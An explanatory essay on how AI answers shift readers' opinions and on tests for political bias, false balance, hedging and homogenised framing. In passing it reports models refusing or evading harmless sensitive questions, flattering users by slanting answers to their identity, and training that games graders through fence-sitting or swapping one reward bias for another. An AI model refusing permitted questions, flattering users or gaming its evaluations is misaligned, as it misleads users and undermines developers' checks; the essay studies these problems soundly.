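A default answer can have a similar effect even if it is accurate and not meant to persuade. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) studied summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests led by the Third World Liberation Front, which demanded more representation of ethnic minorities in universities. According to Yale University's press release on the study, *AI's hidden bias* (2026), 1,912 participants read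 either GPT-4o's default summaries or the Wikipedia entries on the events. Other participants read summaries that GPT-4o had written with a deliberately liberal or conservative slant.

People who read the default summaries expressed more liberal opinions about the events than people who read Wikipedia. The difference was statistically significant but small. Karell describes it as a shift from leaning moderate to leaning somewhat liberal.

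Both deliberately slanted versions also moved opinions in the intended direction. The liberal version did so for readers of every political leaning, while the conservative version had a statistically significant effect only on conservatives. It may also have affected other readers, since a real effect is harder to detect in a subgroup, which is smaller than the full sample.

The main comparison is between GPT-4o and Wikipedia, so it can't show which is closer to a fair account. A summary that gave more space to the strikers' grievances might correct an omission in Wikipedia or exaggerate those grievances. The experiment also covers only two protests and one model from 2024. It does show that a choice of emphasis can influence readers without any false statement. Homogenised framing would multiply this effect on individuals, since everyone who asks the same question tends to get a similar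 summary.

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports, however, that summaries from browsers with built-in AI are less politically biased and less negative in tone. So whether a shared framing leaves the public better or worse informed depends on what people would otherwise have read.

### Product reviews that change tone

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect on shopping decisions. People were "32% more likely" to buy a product after reading an AI summary of a review than after reading the review itself. In a separate experiment, language models summarised product reviews and news interviews. Averaged over the models tested, 26.42% of the summaries had a different sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) from the original.

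The 32% is a difference in percentage points. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that 70 people took part and said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading the original, a relative increase of about 62%. Alessa and colleagues reported in a reply to the paper's reviewers that people were also willing to pay 4.5% more for the same product after reading the summary.

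The researchers chose reviews whose tone the summary had changed from negative or neutral to positive, so these figures don't describe the typical summary. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, gives the direction of each change for four models. Only about 4% of their summaries of Amazon reviews turned a negative or neutral review positive. If each of those summaries raised purchases by 32 points, the average rise over all reviews would be about 1.3 points (4% of 32).

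Changes in the opposite direction could cancel even that. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which affected 6–7% of summaries from three of the models and 21% from the fourth. If a neutral summary discourages buyers, the summaries as a whole might reduce sales.

The statistical result is also less certain than it looks, because the test treats repeated answers from the same person as independent, as does the main test by Juzek and Ward. The researchers report a chi-squared value of 78 for the difference between 84% and 52%. If the groups were equal in size, this corresponds to about 660 purchasing decisions, or nine or ten per person. The true margin of error is probably wider, although a gap of 32 points is large enough that it may well remain statistically significant. The analysis of prices used a method that can account for repeated answers.

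Some of the changes in sentiment may be labelling errors. GPT-4o mini labelled both the reviews and the summaries, and its labels matched customers' star ratings for 92% of the 500 reviews the researchers checked. If its errors on a review and its summary were independent, about 15% of faithful summaries would appear to have changed the sentiment. Three of the four models in the earlier version had rates of changed sentiment of 14.5–16% on Amazon reviews. The errors are probably not independent, and some customers' stars may not match what they wrote, so the share of false alarms could be much lower.

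One of the paper's reviewers also pointed out that it doesn't compare AI summaries with summaries by people. Alessa and colleagues replied that human summaries aren't feasible at this scale, so the relevant question is whether the bias is acceptable. This reply is reasonable for a shop that must choose between an AI summary and none, but it doesn't show that AI summaries distort reviews more than a careful person's would.

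The study shows that a changed framing can have a large effect. It doesn't measure homogenised framing, but repetition would make the effect more serious. A rare error would affect only a few shoppers if each received a fresh summary, but it affects everyone who looks at the product if the shop shows them all the same one.

### Two experts and a tally

The main experiments on false balance come from research on journalism. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether people still see a consensus after reading a comment from one expert on each side. Every participant saw a table with the views of a real panel of experts, such as the number of economists who agreed with a statement, disagreed or were uncertain. A control group saw only the table. The other group also read the two comments, and the instructions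 explained how the researcher had chosen them.

People who read the comments distinguished less clearly between issues with strong and weak expert consensus, and saw less agreement overall, even though everyone had the exact numbers on how far the experts agreed. They were also less likely to think that experts agreed enough on the high-consensus issues to guide government policy. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reports that people who read the comments were about a third less likely to believe there was a consensus.

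Koehler suggests several possible explanations. People often fail to allow for how someone selected the evidence. In an older experiment, participants who watched an interview with a cruel prison guard drew conclusions about guards in general, even when they knew he was unusual. Readers who see two opposing comments may also think that opinion is split roughly evenly, or get a general sense of conflict that makes them less sure of anything. The experiments tested whether the effect exists and did not try to separate these causes.

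Earlier studies cited by Koehler gave less consistent results. Dixon, Clarke and colleagues found that people who read balanced articles about vaccines and autism thought experts were less certain and less united. In two other studies, opposing views increased doubt in some cases but not others, and reduced it on one issue. Those studies compared articles that differed considerably in content, so Koehler's design isolates the effect of the two comments more clearly.

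One possible remedy for journalists is weight-of-evidence reporting, which presents both sides but also tells readers where most experts stand. Koehler's results suggest that this may not be enough, since his participants had that information in numbers. A later study from Northwestern University (2022) is more encouraging. It found that false balance can lead people to doubt the scientific consensus on climate change, but the university's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* adds that a statement emphasising the consensus reduced the weight participants gave to climate change deniers.

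The two results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Koehler added opposing comments for people who already knew the level of agreement, whereas the Northwestern researchers added a statement of consensus for people who read opposing views. A statement can reduce the distortion without removing it. Suppose 80% of readers recognise a consensus when they see only the evidence for it, 45% when they read two opposing experts, and 60% when they read the experts and a statement of consensus. The statement helps, but readers still underestimate the agreement. (These percentages are invented.)

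By the same reasoning, an answer about homeopathy that gives equal space to both sides might mislead readers even if it opened by saying that most researchers find no effect beyond placebo.

The effect on chatbot users might be different for several reasons. A chatbot usually describes both positions in its own voice, while Koehler's participants read real experts' comments. In his first study, which used film reviews, he chose the most positive and most negative extracts, and a milder pair might have less effect. Chatbot users can also ask which side has more support. A test with chatbots would need to give some people an answer that states only the consensus, give others an answer that also presents both sides, and ask both groups how much experts agree. The Infobot experiments didn't make this comparison, because they studied how users responded to a balanced chatbot.

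Koehler measured beliefs about experts, not participants' own opinions. Someone might come to think doctors agree less and still get vaccinated. The experiments are therefore evidence for only one step towards harm, and only for text that people wrote and selected.

### Confidence that misleads

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) extended the trivia experiments by Zhou and colleagues from English to French, German and Japanese. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each added language. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, along with the opening words of an AI answer, such as "I think it's". They had to decide whether to rely on the answer or look it up without seeing the answer itself, so their choice depended mainly on the opening words.

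Participants relied on about 65% of strongly confident openings on average. To estimate how often this would mislead them, the researchers multiplied each language's rate of reliance by the share of GPT-4o's strongly confident answers that were wrong in a separate test:

| Language | Reliance on confident wording | Confident answers that were wrong | Estimated risk of relying on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
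| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

The last column is a rough estimate. It combines people's reliance on answers to geography questions with errors on multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and GPT-4o expressed its confidence because the researchers asked it to. The estimate also assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often, but users who could read a whole answer would reject some obvious mistakes.

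As in the earlier trivia experiments, people relied less on hedged answers. How well this protects them depends on where the hedges go. Take an assistant that answers 100 questions and gets 85 right, and suppose that people rely on 65% of its confident answers and 25% of its hedged ones. The second figure is invented. The table compares three ways of using hedges:

| How the assistant hedges | Correct answers people rely on | Wrong answers people rely on |
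|---|---|---|
| It never hedges | 55 | 10 |
| It hedges every answer | 21 | 4 |
| It hedges 10 of the 15 wrong answers and 5 of the 85 right ones | 53 | 6 |

Hedging everything prevents the most mistakes, but people also lose most of the correct answers. Hedging mainly the wrong answers prevents four mistakes, while people lose two correct answers. A developer who removed all hedges to fix reflexive hedging would return to the results in the first row.

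GPT-4o hedged most often in Japanese, as Japanese speakers themselves tend to, and participants were more willing to rely on answers in Japanese than in English, whether the answers were hedged or confident. Their greater reliance on hedged answers in Japanese therefore doesn't show that constant caveats lose their meaning. The difference also reflects language habits that people acquired long before they used an assistant. To test whether needless caveats lead users to ignore useful ones, an experiment would have to vary how often the same assistant hedges and follow people's choices over time.

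### Consensus and silence

Whether deferring to consensus helps or harms people depends on whether the consensus is right. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* cites earlier research in which language models brought people's views closer to the expert consensus on climate change and weakened their belief in conspiracy theories. This influence was beneficial, but experiments on well-established facts can't measure the harm from deferring to experts when they are wrong.

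In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) studied two kinds of AI summary in an experiment with 144 people on simulated social media threads. One described the discussion in words, and the other gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed. Researchers could adapt this design to study deference by adding strong or weak evidence against the majority view. If people followed the majority equally often in both cases, the summary would be discouraging them from weighing the evidence. Expert opinion would need a separate test, since a majority of experts deserves more weight than a majority of commenters.

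The harm from topic avoidance depends on what people do after they get no answer. Someone who is refused information about polling places may find the official election page within a minute, give up, or ask a less reliable source. Only the first outcome leaves them nearly as well off as a good answer would have. An experiment could randomly give people a refusal, a referral or a full answer to the same harmless but sensitive question, then record where they went next and what they believed a day later. Recording only whether they disliked the refusal would measure approval, which ratings already do.

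*Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* argues, without an experiment, that this harm might add up. It says that safeguards against offensive content can also keep models from discussing sensitive subjects, especially those that concern marginalised groups. It also predicts that models will spread majority accounts of history far more often than minority ones. If people then stopped looking elsewhere, some parts of history could become less widely known even though no model said anything false about them. The argument still needs evidence that people do stop looking elsewhere.

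### Small effects on many people

Many effects that matter across a population are too small for an ordinary experiment to find. Suppose 50% of people support a proposal after reading one answer and 51% after reading another. The approximate number of people needed in each group to detect the difference is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With shares of 0.50 and 0.51, n is about 39,000 per group. Among ten million readers, the same shift is 100,000 people.

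The required number rises with the square of the precision, so detecting a shift half as large takes about four times as many people. For shifts from a starting point of 50%, the formula gives:

| People in each group | Smallest shift the experiment would usually detect | The same shift among ten million readers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26 points | 2.6 million people |
| 1,000 | 6 points | 600,000 people |
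| 10,000 | 2 points | 200,000 people |
| 39,000 | 1 point | 100,000 people |

A null result from an experiment with 50 people per group is therefore almost no evidence against a shift of one point. When an experiment this small does find a significant effect, the estimate is often too high, because only an unusually large difference would have been significant. This is another reason not to apply the shopping result to the general public.

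Researchers can use smaller samples if they measure opinions on a scale before and after people read an answer. If the two measurements have a correlation of 0.8, the required sample falls to about 36% of its previous size (1 − 0.8²), or about 14,000 people per group to detect an equally small shift. That is still many more than took part in the experiments on writing and shopping.

The figure of 100,000 people is a net one. It could mean that 100,000 people moved towards the proposal and none moved away, or that 600,000 moved towards it and 500,000 moved away. A net shift isn't harmful in itself, since the second answer may have given readers better information. The figure gives the size of a possible harm only once someone has shown that the answer misled people.

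Multiplying by ten million also assumes that assistants push everyone in the same direction. If one assistant raised support by one point among half of the readers and another lowered it by one point among the other half, overall support would not change. The effects are less likely to cancel out when assistants frame their answers in similar ways.

### Effects that fade or meet resistance

Karell, in Yale University's account of the history experiment, expects that its modest effects could compound if people often ask chatbots for facts. The total depends on how quickly each effect fades. Suppose a weekly answer moves a reader's opinion by one point on a 100-point scale. If nothing fades, the total reaches 52 points after a year. If half of the accumulated shift disappears each week, the total approaches only two points, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2. An experiment that measures opinion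 only once, straight after reading, can't distinguish these cases.

People may also be less influenced by repeated answers as they get used to them, and they get information from friends, newspapers and other websites too. These sources can offset an assistant's influence if they differ from its answers, but they will reinforce it if those friends and writers use the same assistant.

Distrust can weaken the effect too. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* finds that a model is less persuasive when people think it is politically biased. Most people in the control group did not yet have strong opinions about such bias, but the paper predicts that this will change as politicians and business leaders increasingly question whether popular models are neutral. If so, results from people with no settled view of chatbots may overstate how much the same answers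 will influence them later. The loss of trust would also be harmful, because people who dismiss a slanted summary may also dismiss an accurate correction from the same assistant.

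## Tests that look beyond one answer

Experiments on readers take too long to repeat for every new model, so developers also need to test the answers themselves, including for faults that no rater could find in one answer. They can compare a model's answers to matched questions, score several answers as a set, or wait until users know how an answer turned out. A developer who trains away one habit must also check that another hasn't replaced it.

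### Paired prompts

A paired-prompt test gives a model the same request twice, with the political side reversed, and compares the two answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a version with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, mainly from US politics. The tasks included persuasive essays, funny stories and questions about which research supports a position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair for even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence on both sides. A model would score badly if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one party's position and a few bullet points for the other's, even if a rater would have accepted either answer alone.

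Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The small differences at the top mean little, especially because Anthropic gave Claude standing instructions to be even-handed but gave Gemini and GPT-5 none. In *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026), Anthropic reported similar scores for two newer models, 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

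Anthropic also counted refusals, which ranged from almost none for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4, but polite evasions are harder to catch. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts to check Claude's grading. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The two graders agreed on 92% of even-handedness verdicts, compared with 85% agreement among people in a similar exercise, but models can agree because they make the same mistake.

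Automated grading makes these tests cheap to repeat. The difficult part is choosing fair pairs and deciding which differences count as bias.

### Training for consistency

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, looked for subtler differences, such as caveats that a model adds for only one side. They argue that each choice may be defensible on its own and that the bias shows only in aggregate. Their 50 pairs match subjects with similar roles in US or Western politics, such as Obama with Reagan and socialism with capitalism.

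In one example, GPT-5.5 was asked to criticise Christianity and gave a long numbered list of harms. Asked to do the same for Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and instead criticised particular laws, movements and interpretations. A rater could defend either approach, but would have to see both answers to notice that the model had treated the two religions differently.

Phan and colleagues use two scores. For Sentiment Consistency, a model judge compares the two answers for differences in rhetoric, using a list of 38 techniques. Helpfulness Consistency is the average of the judge's ratings of how helpful each answer is. Despite its name, the second score can't detect unequal help. A model that scores 100% on one side's requests and 50% on the other's gets the same 75% as a model that scores 75% on both.

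They then trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on roughly 1,000 prompts, about half for each goal. The table shows its scores before and after training, alongside the scores of some leading models. The last column gives results on Anthropic's public set of paired requests.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
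| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

GPT-5.5 scores 90% on one test of equal treatment and 38% on another, so a high score is hard to interpret without knowing how the test defines equal treatment. The trained model leads in the first two columns partly because it was trained to improve those scores, although a different model did the final grading. Its 98% on Anthropic's prompts is better evidence of a general change, because those prompts differ substantially from the training prompts.

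The training needed both goals because a model can achieve consistency by hedging everything. If it answers each side with the same caveats and declines to commit itself, the two answers will match. Phan and colleagues therefore multiply the reward for balance by a reward for helpfulness. Suppose a fence-sitting answer scores 1.0 for balance and 0.1 for helpfulness, while a more useful but slightly slanted answer scores 0.5 for each. Adding the scores would favour the fence-sitter by 1.1 to 1.0, but multiplying them favours the useful answer by 0.25 to 0.1. (These scores are invented.)

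### When equal treatment rewards false balance

A detailed, direct answer can still mislead, so helpfulness doesn't protect against false balance. Suppose one user asks which research shows that vaccines cause autism, and another asks which research shows that they don't. An accurate assistant will tell the first user that the claim lacks good evidence and give the second a long list of large studies. A grader who compares the two answers on depth and strength of evidence could mark the pair down. The model could then raise its score by making the weak case look stronger or the strong case look weaker.

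Anthropic says Claude should be factually accurate and should try to represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. But its test measures only even-handedness, opposing perspectives and refusals, not accuracy. An answer counts as offering opposing perspectives if it contains qualifications or counterarguments, so a reflexive hedge can also count.

The training by Phan and colleagues carries a similar risk. For each topic, they wrote instructions that made a model produce one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer, and the judge gave the highest reward for balance to answers halfway between the two. The halfway point is a reasonable target for a dispute about values, but it is false balance if the evidence supports one side's factual claim. They say that their method leaves consensus positions alone, but their consistency scores don't test this. A developer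 could add pairs with deliberately unequal evidence and reward the model for treating the two sides differently.

The answers in a pair may also differ for legitimate reasons, and a judge has to separate those differences from slant. Accurate assessments of Obama and Reagan, for example, should differ because the two presidents did different things.

### Changing the user instead of the question

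OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The wording of the five ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded each answer separately for dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side selectively, or refusing without a valid reason. The grader never compared two answers, so it could miss a slant that is acceptable in each, but average scores for each kind of wording can reveal uneven behaviour. Strongly charged liberal questions produced more bias than strongly charged conservative ones.

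OpenAI treats one-sided coverage as a fault only when several legitimate viewpoints exist and the user hasn't asked for one side. This exempts settled facts in principle, but the grader has to recognise them as settled.

OpenAI reports about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in earlier ones, and estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The second figure depends on how often people discuss politics. If one response in 1,000 concerned politics, up to 10% of those political responses could be biased without the overall share exceeding 0.01%.

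Answers can also change with what users reveal about themselves. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) kept a political news item fixed and added a description of the user, a stated opinion, both or neither. In one case, the news was that stricter air-quality standards had increased investment in renewable energy and raised manufacturers' costs, and the user belonged to an older, Republican-leaning group. Three model judges placed each response on a left–right scale.

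Across 13 models, how much a user's stated opinion swayed a model didn't predict how much a description of the user did. When users supplied both, the model's position usually moved by less than the sum of the two separate effects. A model could therefore pass a test with anonymous prompts and still give each group the slant that group expects. Raters from each group might approve of their own version, while the groups received increasingly different accounts of the same events.

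### Scoring a set of answers

Paired prompts can't detect homogenised framing, since a model can treat both parties equally and still give every user the same two essays. A developer can instead measure how varied a set of answers is, as in the studies of metaphors, or count how many relevant viewpoints the set covers:

coverage = viewpoints represented / viewpoints that people hold on the question

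OvertonScore, a measure from Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2026), applies this idea to model responses. Coverage can include any number of views, whereas approval across opposing sides compares two camps. If residents have four main concerns about a stadium (cost, traffic, noise and jobs), an answer that discusses three of them has a coverage of 75%.

Answers can score high on coverage but low on variety, or the reverse. If every resident receives the same list of all four concerns, coverage is perfect and variety is zero. If each answer discusses one concern in depth, no single answer covers more than 25%, but a set of four can cover everything. The shared list may suit people who read alone, and the in-depth answers may suit a meeting where people pool what they know. Someone also has to decide which viewpoints count. If the list includes a myth because many people believe it, a model can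 raise its coverage through false balance.

Developers can also reward variety during training. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents MoDA, a method that asks one model to answer each prompt in six numbered roles, such as "You are role 1". The roles have no descriptions, so the model has to learn how they should differ. Leaving out penalties for excessive length, switching language and formatting errors, the reward is

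reward = a × quality + b × gate × distance to the most similar other answer

where a and b are weights. The gate is 1 if the answer is good enough and 0 if it isn't. The threshold for each prompt comes from the scores of five answers by the original model. Distance is (1 − cosine similarity) / 2, so an answer with a similarity of 0.8 to its nearest neighbour gets 0.1, and one with a similarity of 0.4 gets 0.3. Because the method recalculates distances for each new group of answers, the reward keeps up as the model changes, unlike a fixed bonus for answers that were once rare.

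When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, Qwen3-8B gave about 18 different shades before the training and 40 after it. On open-ended requests from the dataset behind *Artificial Hivemind*, the average distance between its answers rose from 0.132 to 0.482. Its average score on seven tests of general ability also rose, from 62.9% to 73.2%.

Those seven tests measure ordinary single answers, not the quality of the varied ones. On tasks where the researchers scored the varied answers directly, the results were mixed. On one creative writing test, diversity and quality both rose, but when the model could reason before answering, quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39 as diversity tripled. The gate clearly matters, since a version rewarded only for diversity gave the most varied answers but its accuracy fell sharply.

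Variety can also make an answer less suitable. When asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of the best books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The roles' answers were more varied, but they included *The Night Tiger*, which is arguably a worse answer to that question.

Developers also decide who sees the variety MoDA produces. A user who receives six answers can choose among them. Without a role number, the model returns to its standard behaviour, so users who each get one answer without a role may still get similar ones. A developer could assign roles to users at random, provided the question has several equally good answers.

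Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, intervene earlier in training. They asked base and instruction-trained versions of the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models for stories and measured the entropy of features such as genre and location. Diversity rose with model size in the base models but usually fell in the instruction-trained ones, so larger models lost more diversity from instruction training.

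Their remedy is to label documents with topics and other features during the first stage of training. Later training teaches the model to write a good answer for a given set of labels, but not which labels to choose. In use, the model first generates labels and then an answer to match. For a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity. The method targets the narrowing caused by example answers, not by raters' preferences, and a developer can't add it to a finished model without repeating the expensive first stage.

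### Waiting for the consequences

Users may judge an answer differently once they have acted on it. Suppose two people ask whether the same model of used laptop will run a design program. One assistant tells the first user that it will and gets 5 out of 5. Another warns the second user that the graphics chip is probably too old and gets 3. A month later, the first user has a laptop that can't run the program and lowers the score to 1. The second has bought a different machine and raises the score to 5. Training on the later scores would favor the warning, which the original scores ranked lower.

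Collecting later scores is slow, and many users won't reply. RLHS, a method that Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025, lets the rater see simulated consequences before giving a score. This is faster, but the training depends on the simulation. For example, if simulated users always followed caveats, raters would score responses too highly for caveats that real users ignore.

Delayed judgement works well for topic avoidance and vague advice, because users can report whether they ever found what they needed. It can also reveal false balance if users later learn the facts. It works less well for deference to consensus, since a mistaken guideline may go uncorrected for years. It misses most of the harm from homogenised framing, because each resident may stay satisfied with the answer about cost and never learn that nobody at the meeting mentioned traffic.

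A trial that lasts several weeks can measure effects that can't be seen in the score for a single response. To find out whether needless warnings lead people to ignore useful ones, researchers could give some users an assistant that adds a warning to every health answer and others an assistant that warns only when there is a specific reason. After six weeks, both assistants would give the same important warning, and the researchers would record who followed it.

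For homogenised framing, a trial would have to assign whole groups to different assistants. If half of the people at a stadium meeting used a repetitive assistant and half used a varied one, they would influence one another, and both halves would sit through the same meeting. Assigning towns avoids this problem but requires more people, because residents of one town tend to resemble each other. The required sample grows by a factor of

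1 + (people per town − 1) × correlation within towns

With 50 people per town and a correlation of 0.05 between outcomes in the same town, a trial that assigns whole towns needs about 3.5 times as many people as one that assigns individuals. Detecting the small effects that matter across a population would take even more people.

### Checking that a fix worked

A developer who finds a bias in a reward model may try to remove it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show why the usual checks can't establish that this worked. Most checks apply the corrected reward model to a fixed collection of answers. But training produces new answers, and the correction may lead the model to exploit a different bias in them. The main possible outcomes are:

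| Outcome | Real quality after training | Biases other than the target |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Rises | No change |
| Success with a side effect | Rises | At least one changes |
| Bias substitution | Stays the same or falls | At least one changes |
| Overcorrection | Falls | No change |

Lamparth and colleagues prove that these four outcomes can produce exactly the same results on the fixed collection, even if the tester knows the real quality of every answer in it. They keep the reward model, the correction and the collection unchanged and vary only the reference model. The trained models therefore differ between the four cases, but no score calculated from the collection can show the difference.

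The policy formula for RLHF shows how this can happen. Suppose that, after a correction for length, the reward model gives short, overconfident answers 0.5 more than other answers. At β = 0.1, training multiplies their odds by exp(0.5 / 0.1), or about 148. If 10% of the reference model's answers are short and overconfident, the share rises to 94%. If only one in 10,000 is, the share rises to about 1.5%. A test of the reward model on stored answers would be identical in both cases. (The figures are invented.)

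The proof shows that such cases exist, not that they are common. To see whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a penalty for length. They compared no penalty with penalties of 4 and 8 reward points per 100 tokens, using four training runs for each. From no penalty to the largest one, the results changed as follows:

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
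|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer is stated with more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have reported a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage. The reason is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the pressure moved from length to confidence, but shorter answers may also have given the model less text in which to work out the facts.

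The result matters for reflexive hedging because caveats add length, so a length penalty can remove useful warnings along with needless ones. It could also encourage agreement. In nearly 14,400 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, the responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. In the training experiment, however, sycophancy didn't change significantly.

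Even the bias that a correction targets can persist in another form. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published correction for length bias on five reward models. Across all answers, the average strength of the link between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, four of the models now tended to favour shorter answers, and in three of them this effect was stronger than the influence of length had been before the correction.

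Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to establish success. Twelve reported that real quality improved after training but didn't measure the relevant side effects. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing answers selected or produced with the corrected reward model, starting from at least two different reference models, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. This takes more work than scoring stored answers, and it still covers only the biases that someone thought to measure.

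### Written rules and measured behaviour

Some developers' rules address harm across many answers. Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from Claude, suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might send a given message and choose the response that would be the best policy for all of them. It also asks Claude to be wary of homogenising the world's diversity.

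These two aims can conflict. If Claude looks for the one answer that best serves all 1,000 residents, it may choose the cost answer every time, although a mixture of answers would serve the meeting better. Thinking of a response as a policy is most useful for topic avoidance, because Claude then weighs the many people with a good reason to ask against the few who might misuse the answer.

Anthropic's aims for Claude on political topics can conflict in a similar way. Anthropic has trained Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal, but also wants Claude to be accurate. When one party accepts a scientific finding and the other disputes it, Claude may sound partisan if it states the finding plainly.

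OpenAI's bias test partly measures whether its models follow the Model Spec's rule that almost no topic is off limits. The test counts a political refusal as a fault unless the Model Spec justifies it, and OpenAI found unjustified refusals to be rare. But OpenAI used its own questions and grader, and the test doesn't score reflexive hedging separately.

Rules can also have unintended effects on behaviour. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness, Sentiment Consistency rose and Helpfulness Consistency fell by about as much. Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model acknowledges opposing political perspectives substantially more often than Opus 4.7. This may well be an improvement in disputes about values, but it could be false balance when the question is one of settled fact. Anthropic describes Opus 5's results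 on bias and integrity as comparable to those for Opus 4.8.

The tests are useful for different habits:

| Habit | Paired prompts | Sets of answers | Delayed judgement | Side effects to check after a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False balance | Reveal unequal standards in comparable disputes, but can reward false balance on facts | Coverage scores can reward it if they count myths | Reveals it if users later learn the facts | Overstating the consensus on open questions |
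| Reflexive hedging | Reveal caveats attached to one side, but not equal hedging of both | Show whether the same caveats appear whatever the evidence, if the set includes different questions | Can show whether users learn to ignore warnings | Overconfidence and lower accuracy |
| Homogenised framing | Mostly miss it | Measure it directly | Misses it unless the trial compares groups | Irrelevant or lower-quality answers |
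| Deference to consensus | Reveal it if the pairs vary the strength of the evidence against the consensus | Show how many users would get the same mistake, if the truth is known | Reveals it only once the consensus changes | False balance on settled facts |
| Topic avoidance | Reveal refusals of one side, but graders may pass polite evasions | Show which viewpoints are always missing | Shows whether users found the information elsewhere | More false answers |
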